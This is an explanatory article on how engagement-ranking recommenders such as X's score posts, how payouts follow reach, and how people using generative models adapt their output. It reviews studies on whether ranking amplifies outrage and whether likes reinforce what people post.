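# How recommender reward shapes what people make with generative models

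## What does a recommender reward, and where do generative models come in?

A recommender is the software that chooses which posts each user of a social platform sees, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) each run one that ranks posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning user actions the platform can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching. People whose posts the recommender favours gain readers, reactions and followers, and on many platforms they also get paid.

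Since about 2022, a growing number of these people have made their posts with generative models, programs that produce text, images or video from a short written request. These models make posts easy to produce, but a recommender determines whether anyone sees them, so what it ranks highly has some influence on what people ask the models for and which results they publish. The extent of that influence is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the ranking works.

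### From a pool of posts to a feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page guide, divides a recommender's work into four stages. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses quick, rough methods to cut the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to a manageable set. Ranking then scores each candidate, and re-ranking adjusts the order slightly for other purposes, such as keeping five posts by one person from appearing in a row.

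X shows these stages most clearly because it is the only major network to publish parts of its ranking code, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes. According to the guide X (2026) published with the code, the candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network then estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, along with the probabilities of many other actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the code X released in August 2026, traces a request in which a few thousand candidates go in, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 reach the screen.

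The predictions come mostly from records of past behaviour. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the system estimates how a user will act on a post from how similar users acted on similar posts. By his arithmetic, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years creates a record of their behaviour on more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any one person. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are more accurate in aggregate, over millions of users, and that is also the level at which they affect people who make posts.

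Narayanan argues that platforms optimize for engagement, rather than something closer to what users value, for a practical reason. A platform may care about revenue or about people's satisfaction over years, but the software can't use either to choose which post to show next. A like or a skipped video arrives within seconds, for every post, so engagement stands in for the larger goals. Which kind of engagement matters most depends on how the platform sells advertising. Edelson and colleagues, in a comparison of feed algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the view, and so want people to keep watching, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action such as a click, and so want people to interact.

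### The ranking score

The ranking score is the number that puts the candidates in order. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The trained network produces the probabilities, which differ for every pair of user and post. The weights are a short list of numbers that the platform's staff set by hand to express how much the platform wants each action.

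An invented example shows how much depends on them. Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies when it ranks two posts for the same user, one calm and one hostile. The calm post is more likely to get a like, and the hostile one is more likely to get a reply.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score, both weights 1 | Score, like 1 and reply 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
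| Calm | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.08 |
| Hostile | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.18 |

With equal weights, the calm post scores higher, 0.052 to 0.040. If a reply counts 15 times as much as a like, the hostile post scores more than twice as high as the calm one, even though the posts and the user are the same. The order flips once the reply weight exceeds 2.5 times the like weight. People at the platform may choose such a weight because they want more conversation, without intending to promote hostility.

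Real weights have been well above that tipping point. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen read it as valuing a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets, which makes a reply worth 54 likes, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. In the August 2026 code, JOPR found a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, a ratio of ten. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20, or 40 times that of a like, a ratio that Antipov (2026) also reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Under the August 2026 weights for likes and replies, the hostile one of the two invented posts still scores higher, 0.065 to 0.035.

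But X's real formula, unlike the toy version, also subtracts for the predicted chance that a user will mute or block the author, report the post, or mark it "not interested". The "not interested" weight was -43.2 in August 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. At that weight, the hostile post loses its whole lead if its chance of being marked "not interested" is more than 0.0007 higher than the calm post's. So a large reply weight alone doesn't determine whether hostile posts score higher. That depends on how many people reply to an angry post for each one who marks it "not interested", which has to be measured.

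JOPR explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions that have already happened. A report therefore doesn't cancel a fixed number of likes, though people often read the weights that way. For example, X's weight for a report is -234, and a claim circulated that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also get large weights partly because they are rare, since their tiny probabilities would otherwise barely affect the sum.

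X also adjusts the formula every few weeks, so anyone who makes posts to suit it is aiming at a changing target. By early December 2026, in Mick's reading, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had reached -55.72. X had also written labels for posts that fish for replies, and their stated effect is that predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score. Mick could not confirm that this was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

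### From score to reach, and from reach to money

A post with a higher score appears higher in the feed, where more people see it before they stop scrolling. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. But a post's reach isn't proportional to its score. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* against reading this as two to four times the audience. The first people to see a post may share it or ignore it, which affects who sees it next. In a simulation from his earlier essay, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed how far it spread, while making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach tenfold.

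Platforms also adjust the score after the sum, and some of X's adjustments matter a good deal to anyone publishing in bulk. In the August code, as JOPR describes it, a second post by the same author in one user's feed keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The code can also raise one post that few people have seen, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about fifteenth place to test how people react.

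That help for newcomers is part of a longer shift. Older feeds showed people posts from accounts they had chosen, so a publisher had to build a following first. A feed like TikTok's distributes each post mostly according to that post's own score, so an account opened last week can reach a million people. But results also become very uneven. Narayanan cites a 2022 paper which found that the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos drew 76% of its views, and that an account's most-viewed video had, on average, 64 times the views of its median one, compared with 40 times on YouTube.

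Creators can make money from reach by selling sponsorships or sending viewers to a shop. The most direct route is a payout programme, in which the platform pays creators according to views or other engagement. Some programmes share the income from advertisements shown with a post, and others pay a rate per thousand views out of a fund. Most admit only accounts above some threshold of followers or views, and the rules on which posts qualify differ by platform.

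In a second invented example, a programme pays 50 cents per thousand views, and an account's typical video gets 2,000 views and earns a dollar. If the account's best video gets 64 times as many views, the average multiple on TikTok, it earns $64. Most of the income comes from a few hits, and the creator cannot tell in advance which videos will be hits.

If a payout programme pays by views, and views depend on the ranking score, then whatever raises the score also raises the payment. The programme therefore inherits the recommender's judgement of quality, even if it makes none of its own. "Recommender reward" here means all the reach, reactions, followers and money that a maker gains from a higher ranking score.

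### The content pipeline

An operator is a person or firm that uses generative models to produce and publish content. Some operators post only once, but those who work for reach or income tend to repeat the same steps, and this repetition lets the recommender's reward influence the output.

A hypothetical operator runs an account of short history videos. On Monday she asks a language model for thirty scripts and has a video model turn the best of them into clips. She picks eight and publishes them over the week. On Sunday she checks the platform's dashboard for views, watch time, comments, new followers and earnings. Two clips about betrayals did well, and a careful one about canal-building did not. The next Monday she asks for scripts about betrayals. This cycle of generating, choosing, publishing, reading the metrics and adjusting is a content pipeline.

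The generative model stays the same during this loop and would write about canals as readily as before. The reward acts through the operator, who drops what failed and asks for more of what worked. After some months, the account may look as though somebody had trained a model to produce betrayals. Software can take over the operator's part, since a language model can rank drafts or read a dashboard and rewrite the next request.

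The operator learns slowly from this loop, though, because the metrics are noisy. Narayanan describes a 2016 attempt to predict how many retweets a tweet would get. The best model explained no more than half of the variation and did hardly better than one that used only who had posted the tweet. An operator who changes course after every hit will often be reacting to luck. She needs many posts to detect a real difference between canals and betrayals, and generative models make it easy to produce them.

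### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Public argument about AI content tends to run together the model's training, the operator's purpose and the platform's reward. Each has a different author.

A generative model's objective is what its developer trained it to do. A language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, and then to give answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, judge helpful and acceptable. An image model learns to produce pictures that match a description. Neither objective normally includes reach on social media. The developer also sets a policy, made up of terms of use and trained refusals, that limits what the model will produce on request.

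The operator's objective is whatever she wants from publishing, such as income, votes for a candidate, customers for a bakery, or amusement. Two operators can want opposite things from the same model under the same policy.

The platform's reward is what a creator actually gets from the score and the payout programme, which can differ from what the platform's staff want to reward. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and lurid, misleading thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube wanted satisfied viewers rather than just clicks, so it switched to ranking by expected watch time. Platforms can also withhold a reward that the score would otherwise give, through policies on what may appear and who may earn from it.

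Keeping the three apart prevents some bad inferences. A stream of furious political posts written by a chatbot is not evidence that its developer trained it to be furious, or that the operator is angry. The operator may have no political views and simply be following the engagement metrics. The distinction breaks down in one case, when somebody trains a generative model directly on engagement data, with predicted likes or clicks as the score to maximise. The platform's reward then becomes the model's objective, without an operator having to steer the model towards it.

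Observers of AI content have claimed that platform metrics, more than developers' policies, determine what people try to make with generative models. This claim could be tested with two comparisons. The first would change what the feed or payout programme rewards, while holding the model and its policy fixed, to see whether operators make different things. In the second, the reward would stay fixed while the developer tightened its policy. Operators might then make different things, or they might keep making the same things by rewording their requests or switching to another model.

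## Does engagement ranking favour outrage and hostility toward the other side?

The invented example of ranking calm and hostile posts assumed that hostility draws more replies. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly with political posts in the United States. Their evidence bears on two separate claims. The first is that users react more to hostile posts, and the second is that ranking by engagement gives those posts more reach than users' reactions alone would.

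Either claim could be true without the other. On a platform that showed posts in chronological order, users could still share hostile posts more often than calm ones. And a recommender with heavy enough penalties, like X's for "not interested", might rank hostile posts low even when they get many replies. Someone who makes posts for reach gains from both effects, because hostile posts draw more shares and comments, and the ranking then shows them to more people who might react.

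The hostility in this research takes two main forms. Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, expressed with blame or a call for punishment. Out-group animosity is hostility toward a group the speaker does not belong to, in these studies nearly always the opposing party. The two often occur together, but people can be outraged at a leader of their own party, or mock the other party without making a moral complaint.

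### Which political posts people share

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts, about 830,000 from liberal and conservative news outlets and the rest from members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to liberals or conservatives, using lists of politicians' names and labels such as "far-right". They also counted positive words, negative words and "moral-emotional" words, which carry both a moral judgement and a feeling. They then estimated how shares changed with each additional word of a given kind, controlling for factors such as the account's follower count and whether the post had a link or picture.

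On average, each word about the other side went with 67% higher odds of a share. That effect was about 4.8 times as strong as the effect of a negative word, and 6.7 times as strong as that of a moral-emotional word. It also varied a good deal from one group of accounts to another:

| Accounts | Platform | Change in shares per word about own side | Change in shares per word about other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
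| Liberal news outlets | Twitter | +10% | +46% |
| Liberal news outlets | Facebook | 0% | +57% |
| Conservative news outlets | Twitter | +23% | +29% |
| Conservative news outlets | Facebook | +37% | +35% |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | -25% | +113% |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | +2% | +58% |
| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | -15% | +180% |
| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | +20% | +65% |

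Members of Congress gained the most from mentioning the other side. Rathje and colleagues suggest this may be because they carry a party label and have partisan followers. On Twitter, they got fewer retweets when they mentioned their own side. Conservative outlets on Facebook are the exception in the table, since words about their own side did slightly better than words about the other.

In the Facebook news posts, each word about the other side multiplied "angry" reactions by 3.33 for liberal outlets and 1.83 for conservative ones. It multiplied "haha" reactions by 2.92 and 2.47 respectively, so mockery may have contributed about as much to engagement as anger did. Words about an outlet's own side went with more "love" reactions.

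The researchers counted mentions of the other side, which need not be hostile, so these figures are weaker evidence about hostility than the paper's title suggests. One of the most retweeted posts from a conservative outlet was plainly derisive, inviting readers to watch "Joe Biden's latest brain freeze". But one of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet, with 82,886 shares on Facebook, simply announced Donald Trump's impeachment, which any outlet would have reported.

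The impeachment post also shows why the 67% is only a correlation. A big event puts a politician's name into a post and also gives people a reason to share it, so the name itself may have had no effect on sharing. Controlling for follower numbers doesn't rule this out. Measuring the effect of the words themselves would require varying them at random while keeping the news the same.

Ranking may also have affected the share counts, because Facebook and Twitter already ranked posts in the years the data cover. If a recommender put posts about the other side higher in the feed, more people had the chance to share them. It is therefore unknown how much of the 67% reflects users' reactions and how much reflects ranking.

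### The dispute over moral contagion

Earlier research on moral-emotional words had faced this problem. In 2017, the psychologist William Brady and colleagues reported that each such word in a tweet about gun control, same-sex marriage or climate change was associated with about 20% more retweets. They called this pattern moral contagion.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged the moral contagion model in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). They compared it with a deliberately absurd model, "XYZ contagion", in which the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet predicts how far it spreads. The moral contagion model performed no better. They argued that in huge, noisy datasets almost any feature of a text will have a statistically significant correlation with sharing, and that the result can depend on which control variables the analyst includes.

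Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a preregistered replication and a pooled estimate from 27 studies. The pooled estimate was about 13% more sharing per moral-emotional word, less than the original figure but still well above zero. Rathje and colleagues' estimates are similar, at 10 to 17% for news outlets and 5 to 10% for members of Congress.

The reply deals with half of the criticism, because an association of roughly the same size on two platforms and across many samples is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. But the replications are also correlational, so they don't show whether the words cause the sharing. The evidence on words about the other side has the same limitation. That association is much larger and hardly changed when the researchers removed the control variables, so it depends less on the analyst's choices, but it could still come from the events that put the other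 side in the news.

### What ranking added on Twitter

Testing the second claim requires comparing a ranked feed with what the same person would have seen without ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, and explained why it isn't quite enough.

If emotional tweets get more retweets, the recommender may have promoted them, but users may also have chosen to follow emotional people. Similarly, research on YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many observers had thought that recommendations drew viewers down "rabbit holes" to those channels.

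Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed of accounts the user follows resolves that objection, but users may still prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts and have no way to ask for more of them. The ranking would then show them the tweets they would have chosen themselves. To check this, the researchers also had to ask users what they wanted.

Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected for each person, hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, mixed in random order, for the emotions the author expressed and the emotions the tweet aroused. For political tweets, participants also judged whether the author expressed animosity toward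 the other side. They were judging hostility directly, which avoids the problem with counting names.

The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the chronological tweets varied. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would have been angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Out-group animosity and partisanship were each 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked tweets, and the differences in sadness and anxiety were slightly smaller. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead, they found the same general pattern.

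The ranked political tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. But readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness.

The survey also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Their answers are stated preferences, meaning what users say they want rather than what they click on. Among political tweets, users did not prefer the ones the ranking had selected. This counts against the idea that Twitter was only giving users the angry politics they would have said they wanted.

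The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the collected tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than the engagement-ranked timeline. However, it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's own politics, so asking people what they want could reduce hostility partly by showing them less from the other side. The third timeline was also an exploratory simulation using tweets that Twitter had already served, and nobody used it as a feed.

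The audit covers only the top ten tweets, and Twitter has changed its formula many times since. The ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, while the chronological feed could not. Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from including those tweets rather than from how Twitter weighed them, and the audit can't separate the two effects.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

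An outside researcher can observe X's ranking but can't change it. Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles the old Twitter, lets anyone build a feed that users can adopt. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used this to run an experiment with a ranking they wrote themselves.

The study enrolled 2,000 active Bluesky users, all American citizens who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. Participants agreed to log in twice a day, post or react at least three times a week, and fill in a weekly survey. Of the 1,834 who ever opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three groups.

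The control feed showed the newest posts first. The engagement feed started from the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and the past week, and selected those most similar to what the participant had liked. The researchers designed it to resemble the feeds of X and Meta, though it did not use either company's code.

The third feed, called "diversified extremity", also ranked posts by predicted engagement, but it adjusted the scores of posts on civic subjects. It lowered a civic post's score if the post was likely to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. It also lowered the score if the author was a "superposter", someone who posts more than five times in 24 hours, as roughly the top 1% of users do. It raised the score if the post made a reasoned point without disrespect.

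In a pilot, these adjustments were mild. The researchers multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a factor that ranged from 0.965 for a purely toxic post to 1.02 for a purely constructive one, so a purely toxic post with 1,000 likes would tie with a purely constructive post with about 690. The re-ranking still reduced the toxic share of the top 250 posts from 4.3% to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% on Bluesky as a whole.

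In the experiment, the engagement feed increased the share of moral, emotional, political and toxic posts that participants saw, compared with the chronological feed. Northwestern University's press release *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports the largest increases for moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Brady's business school, gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may describe outrage only. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the posts in a chronological feed expressed outrage, an 80% increase would bring that to 18%.

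This is the strongest evidence that ranking itself adds hostility, because participants were assigned feeds at random and the researchers knew exactly what each feed did. They could also examine where the hostile posts came from, which the Twitter audit could not establish. Brady and colleagues found that posts from strangers were more toxic than posts from followed accounts in every week of the study. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from strangers were toxic, compared with 10.0% from followed accounts. Much of the effect thus came from letting in posts that were popular across the whole network, which is also how a new account with no followers has to reach people.

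Toxic posts were still a minority, at about 6% of posts across Bluesky, while nearly a quarter of posts used political language, according to Kellogg Insight. The pool of posts available to rank also changed during the study. Bluesky grew quickly that autumn, and in a sample of 2,862 frequent posters, those who had joined since September expressed slightly more moral outrage than older members, but no more toxicity. After the election, political discussion increased in all three feeds, and the gap between the engagement and chronological feeds widened. The ranking formula had not changed, so a formula's effect on outrage depends partly on what people are posting.

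### What the third feed changed

The diversified extremity feed showed less moral, negative, toxic and political content than the engagement feed, both before and after the election. It showed less content expressing positive emotion than the engagement feed before the election and more afterwards, according to the Brady team's replies to reviewers. After the election, participants with the diversified extremity feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

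The scoring rule penalises toxic posts directly, although Kellogg Insight presents the result as coming from turning down the loudest accounts, without any decision about content. Some of the fall in toxicity therefore follows directly from the rule. The falls in moral and political content are more informative, because the rule targeted neither.

The feed was designed to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. Brady and colleagues traced this to two causes. First, about 10% of the posts that their software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically by making a reasoned argument and adding a sentence of condemnation, and the engagement feed showed many of these. Second, superposters wrote more constructive posts than other people, on average, as well as more toxic ones, so showing less from them removed some of both.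 Once the researchers excluded posts that were both constructive and outraged, the engagement feed no longer showed more constructive content than the chronological feed.

A post can contain both outrage and argument, so one that reasons carefully and then condemns somebody can benefit from engagement ranking, just as a crude insult can.

### What participants believed and did

The engagement feed led participants to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. But they also judged toxic political posts to be about five points less acceptable to others, on a 100-point scale, than participants with the chronological feed did. Brady's explanation, in Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts often come with heated arguments, which readers take as a sign that people disapprove.

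Participants' positions on abortion, immigration, gun control and other issues did not become significantly more extreme. Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed also did not significantly change their posting, liking or sharing.

That last result is uncertain because few participants engaged with hostile content under any of the feeds, which makes changes hard to detect. For most kinds of content, the estimates in Brady and colleagues' replies to reviewers rule out only very large changes, roughly a 50 to 70% fall or a 100 to 175% rise. Reactions to moral or political posts could have risen by half without the study being able to detect it.

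The experiment also changed only what participants saw, not how the recommender treated the posts they wrote. An angry post earned a participant in the engagement group no more reach than it would have earned in the chronological group. Because participants got no new reward for outrage, their behaviour is little evidence of whether people learn from likes and reach.

### Why replies can pull a feed toward hostility

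The Bluesky experiment shows that an engagement ranking can amplify outrage, but it doesn't identify which kind of engagement is responsible. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer for X that centres on replies.

The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's recommender selects. Participants also filled in a standard psychological survey that scores 19 basic values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts for the same values and compared those scores with the participants' own.

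Posts from accounts people followed mostly fitted their values, while posts the recommender promoted tended to clash with those values. To explain the difference, Epstein and colleagues examined how people interact with posts. Likes are the most common response, and people mostly like posts that fit their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions in the study, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they often went to posts that the person objected to. The feed seemed to reflect replies far more than likes.

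On this account, the loop has four steps:

1. X shows a user a post that offends her values.
2. She writes a reply to object.
3. The recommender treats the reply as a strong sign of interest.
4. She gets more posts of the same kind, and objects to some of those too.

The published weights make this plausible. In X's code from August 2026, a reply counts for ten likes. If every other interaction were a like, the 6.8% that were replies would carry about 42% of the total weight. This estimate is rough because the weights apply to predicted interactions, not actual ones, and because the researchers studied the feed of autumn 2024, which may have used different weights. Still, a rare action can strongly affect a ranking if its weight is large enough.

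The evidence for the loop itself is observational. The researchers inferred the influence of replies from what appeared in people's feeds, but could not test this by changing the weight on replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported part of their account. According to 404 Media, he said on X that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait" (posts that try to provoke anger), and that the company had changed the predictor.

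In their own article, Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers write that people engage with plenty of posts they agree with, and that they engage with posts they disagree with mainly by replying. A Stanford University press release, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, describes the finding more broadly, as a tendency for users to engage more with content they disagree with. The difference matters to somebody choosing what to post. If the pattern is mostly limited to replies, annoying people is rewarded on platforms that give replies a high weight, rather than on every platform.

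The clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to, which would make the loop stronger. Epstein told 404 Media that X may also have more right-wing content, and that he would need more research to tell the two explanations apart.

A post can also clash with a reader's values without being hostile, as a calm post in favour of stricter policing might. The feed was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature. So this study explains how a feed comes to show people things they object to, but only indirectly how it comes to show them insults.

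In another experiment on X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues had American users switch between the ranked and the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They found that the ranked feed promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news media. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that using the ranked feed moved users' political opinions toward more conservative positions, and that this effect persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. But the ranked feed did not significantly change affective polarisation, which is dislike of people on the other political side as distinct from disagreement with their views.

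### When solidarity does better

Hostility doesn't always get the most engagement. In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025), Malia Marks and colleagues examined Facebook posts by American politicians, commentators and news outlets around two events in July 2024: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. After the shooting, posts from the Republican side that expressed unity got more engagement, while those attacking Democrats got less. After Biden withdrew, posts expressing unity got more engagement on the Democratic side.

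Like Rathje's group, Marks and colleagues measured reactions, so they cannot tell how much of the change came from Facebook's ranking. Their result also covers only a few weeks. Still, it rules out the simplest version of the first claim, that users always respond most to attacks on the other side. In each case, the party shaken by the event responded to expressions of support for its own people.

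This seems to conflict with the Bluesky experiment, in which outrage gained more from ranking after an election than before it, but the two studies covered different events and measured different things. Bluesky's users lean left, and in November 2024 most of them had probably just seen their candidate lose, which is a more obvious reason for anger at the other side than an attack on one's own leader. Brady and colleagues measured what a feed showed people, whereas Marks and colleagues measured how people responded. A post about unity can therefore do well among a party's supporters while an outraged post reaches more strangers.

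The reward for hostility therefore depends on who is posting, what has just happened, and which user actions the platform counts. Before 2021, tweets by members of Congress that named the other party got far more retweets than those that named their own. Conservative news outlets' Facebook posts in the same period did about equally well whichever side they named. An angry political post from an unknown account had a good chance of spreading on a feed that, like X's in 2024, included popular posts from strangers and gave replies a high weight. The same post would have had a worse chance on a feed that penalised toxic posts, and perhaps also in the days after an attack on the leader of the account's own side.

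Nearly all of this evidence concerns American politics, and most of it concerns posts on text-based networks. None of these studies measured a video feed that ranks mainly by watch time, such as TikTok's or YouTube's. An angry video might hold viewers to the end or drive them away in the first few seconds, and we can't tell which from counts of retweets and replies. The hypothetical operator who makes clips about betrayals and canals would learn little from this evidence about whether her next script should be angrier.

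## Do people change what they make in response to likes, reach and money?

A feed that favours outrage will change what people make only if they respond to the reward. Psychologists have studied two ways they might do so. In reinforcement learning, people repeat behaviour that was rewarded. For example, someone posts an angry comment, gets more likes than usual, and posts another. In norm learning, people copy what seems usual or approved around them. Someone may start posting angrily because her feed is full of angry posts, even if nobody has ever liked one of hers.

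A recommender affects both kinds of learning. It determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it, and it selects the posts from which users learn what is normal. Most of the evidence predates the widespread use of generative models and concerns people who wrote or filmed their own material.

### Learning from likes

In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, a person has an expectation of how much reward an action will bring, and corrects it each time:

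new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the result and what the person expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that error she uses to update her expectation.

Suppose a user expects 12 likes for a calm post and 10 for an angry one. She posts something angry and gets 30. With a learning rate of 0.2, her expectation for angry posts rises by 4, to 14, so she now expects more likes for an angry post than for a calm one. If the next angry post also gets 30 likes, her expectation rises by only 3.2, because 30 is closer to what she expected.

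*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares for moral outrage on one day predicted more outrage from the same person the next. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest, who were less political, about a passenger whom United Airlines had forced off a plane. The researchers controlled for the user's recent outrage, number of followers and feedback on other tweets, among other things.

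When feedback for outrage doubled, for example from 5 likes and shares per tweet to 10, users posted 2 to 3% more tweets expressing outrage the next day. The researchers argue that this small effect can add up over time, and that it may be larger for political leaders and others whose feedback can increase by much more than that. But it probably doesn't compound indefinitely, since a user who has come to expect ten likes learns nothing new from getting ten again. Consistent with this, recent feedback mattered less to people who had been tweeting for longer.

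In both groups, users expressed more outrage after it had earned more feedback than the previous week's average, but only the Kavanaugh group expressed less after disappointing feedback. Brady and colleagues suggest that users notice likes more than missing likes, which would make outrage easier to pick up than to drop.

People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage than people with similar politics in less extreme networks, but they responded less to feedback. This fits norm learning, because people who already see that outrage is normal have less need to learn it from likes. However, outraged people may choose to follow extreme accounts, and tweet histories can't rule that out.

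The researchers ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their network. Half of the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. In each of 30 rounds, all participants then chose either an outraged or a neutral tweet to post, with instructions to collect as many likes as possible.

In the first round, before anyone had received a like, about five in six participants with the outraged network chose the outraged tweet, compared with just over a third of those with the neutral network. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups learned to choose them more often. The neutral group learned faster.

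In the second experiment, likes rewarded whichever kind of tweet was normal in the participant's network. Participants in a neutral network learned from the likes to post neutral tweets, and the effect of feedback was somewhat stronger for them than for participants learning to post outrage.

These experiments don't measure how much people care about likes, since the researchers told participants to pursue likes and gave them ready-made tweets to choose from. That task is artificial for an ordinary user, but fairly close to what the hypothetical operator does when he wants reach and picks eight scripts out of thirty. Brady and colleagues also measured only what people expressed, and note that social media may separate expressing outrage from feeling it.

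### More attention, more posts

Other researchers have measured how much people post rather than what they post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, compared posting to a rat pressing a lever for food. In their model, posting takes effort, but a user who waits misses the likes another post would have brought. When likes come in faster, the user misses more of them by waiting, so people should post sooner.

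The researchers tested the model on about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on forums for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On Instagram, people waited about 18%, or eight hours, less between posts when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18%. In an experiment, 176 people shared memes (joke images with captions) for 25 minutes, and the researchers changed the number of likes halfway through. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

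The effects are much larger when a post goes viral. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used records of two billion posts on Reddit, a network of discussion forums where most users are anonymous and the site does not pay them. He defined viral posts as those in the top fifth for upvotes, Reddit's version of likes. Over the month after a post went viral, the person who wrote it produced 183% more posts per day, relative to people whose comparable posts did not go viral. On TikTok, the increase was 190%, though some of those creators may have been hoping for money as well as attention.

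Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which bots added AI-written comments to Reddit posts at random. Receiving three comments led people to write 15% more posts over the next week. Receiving six had no effect on average, partly because other users were more likely to downvote those comments or accuse the accounts of being bots. In the observational data, the first 20 upvotes raised output substantially, while the next 200 raised it only modestly. A platform that wants more posts therefore gains more by giving many people a small audience than by adding to the audience of a few.

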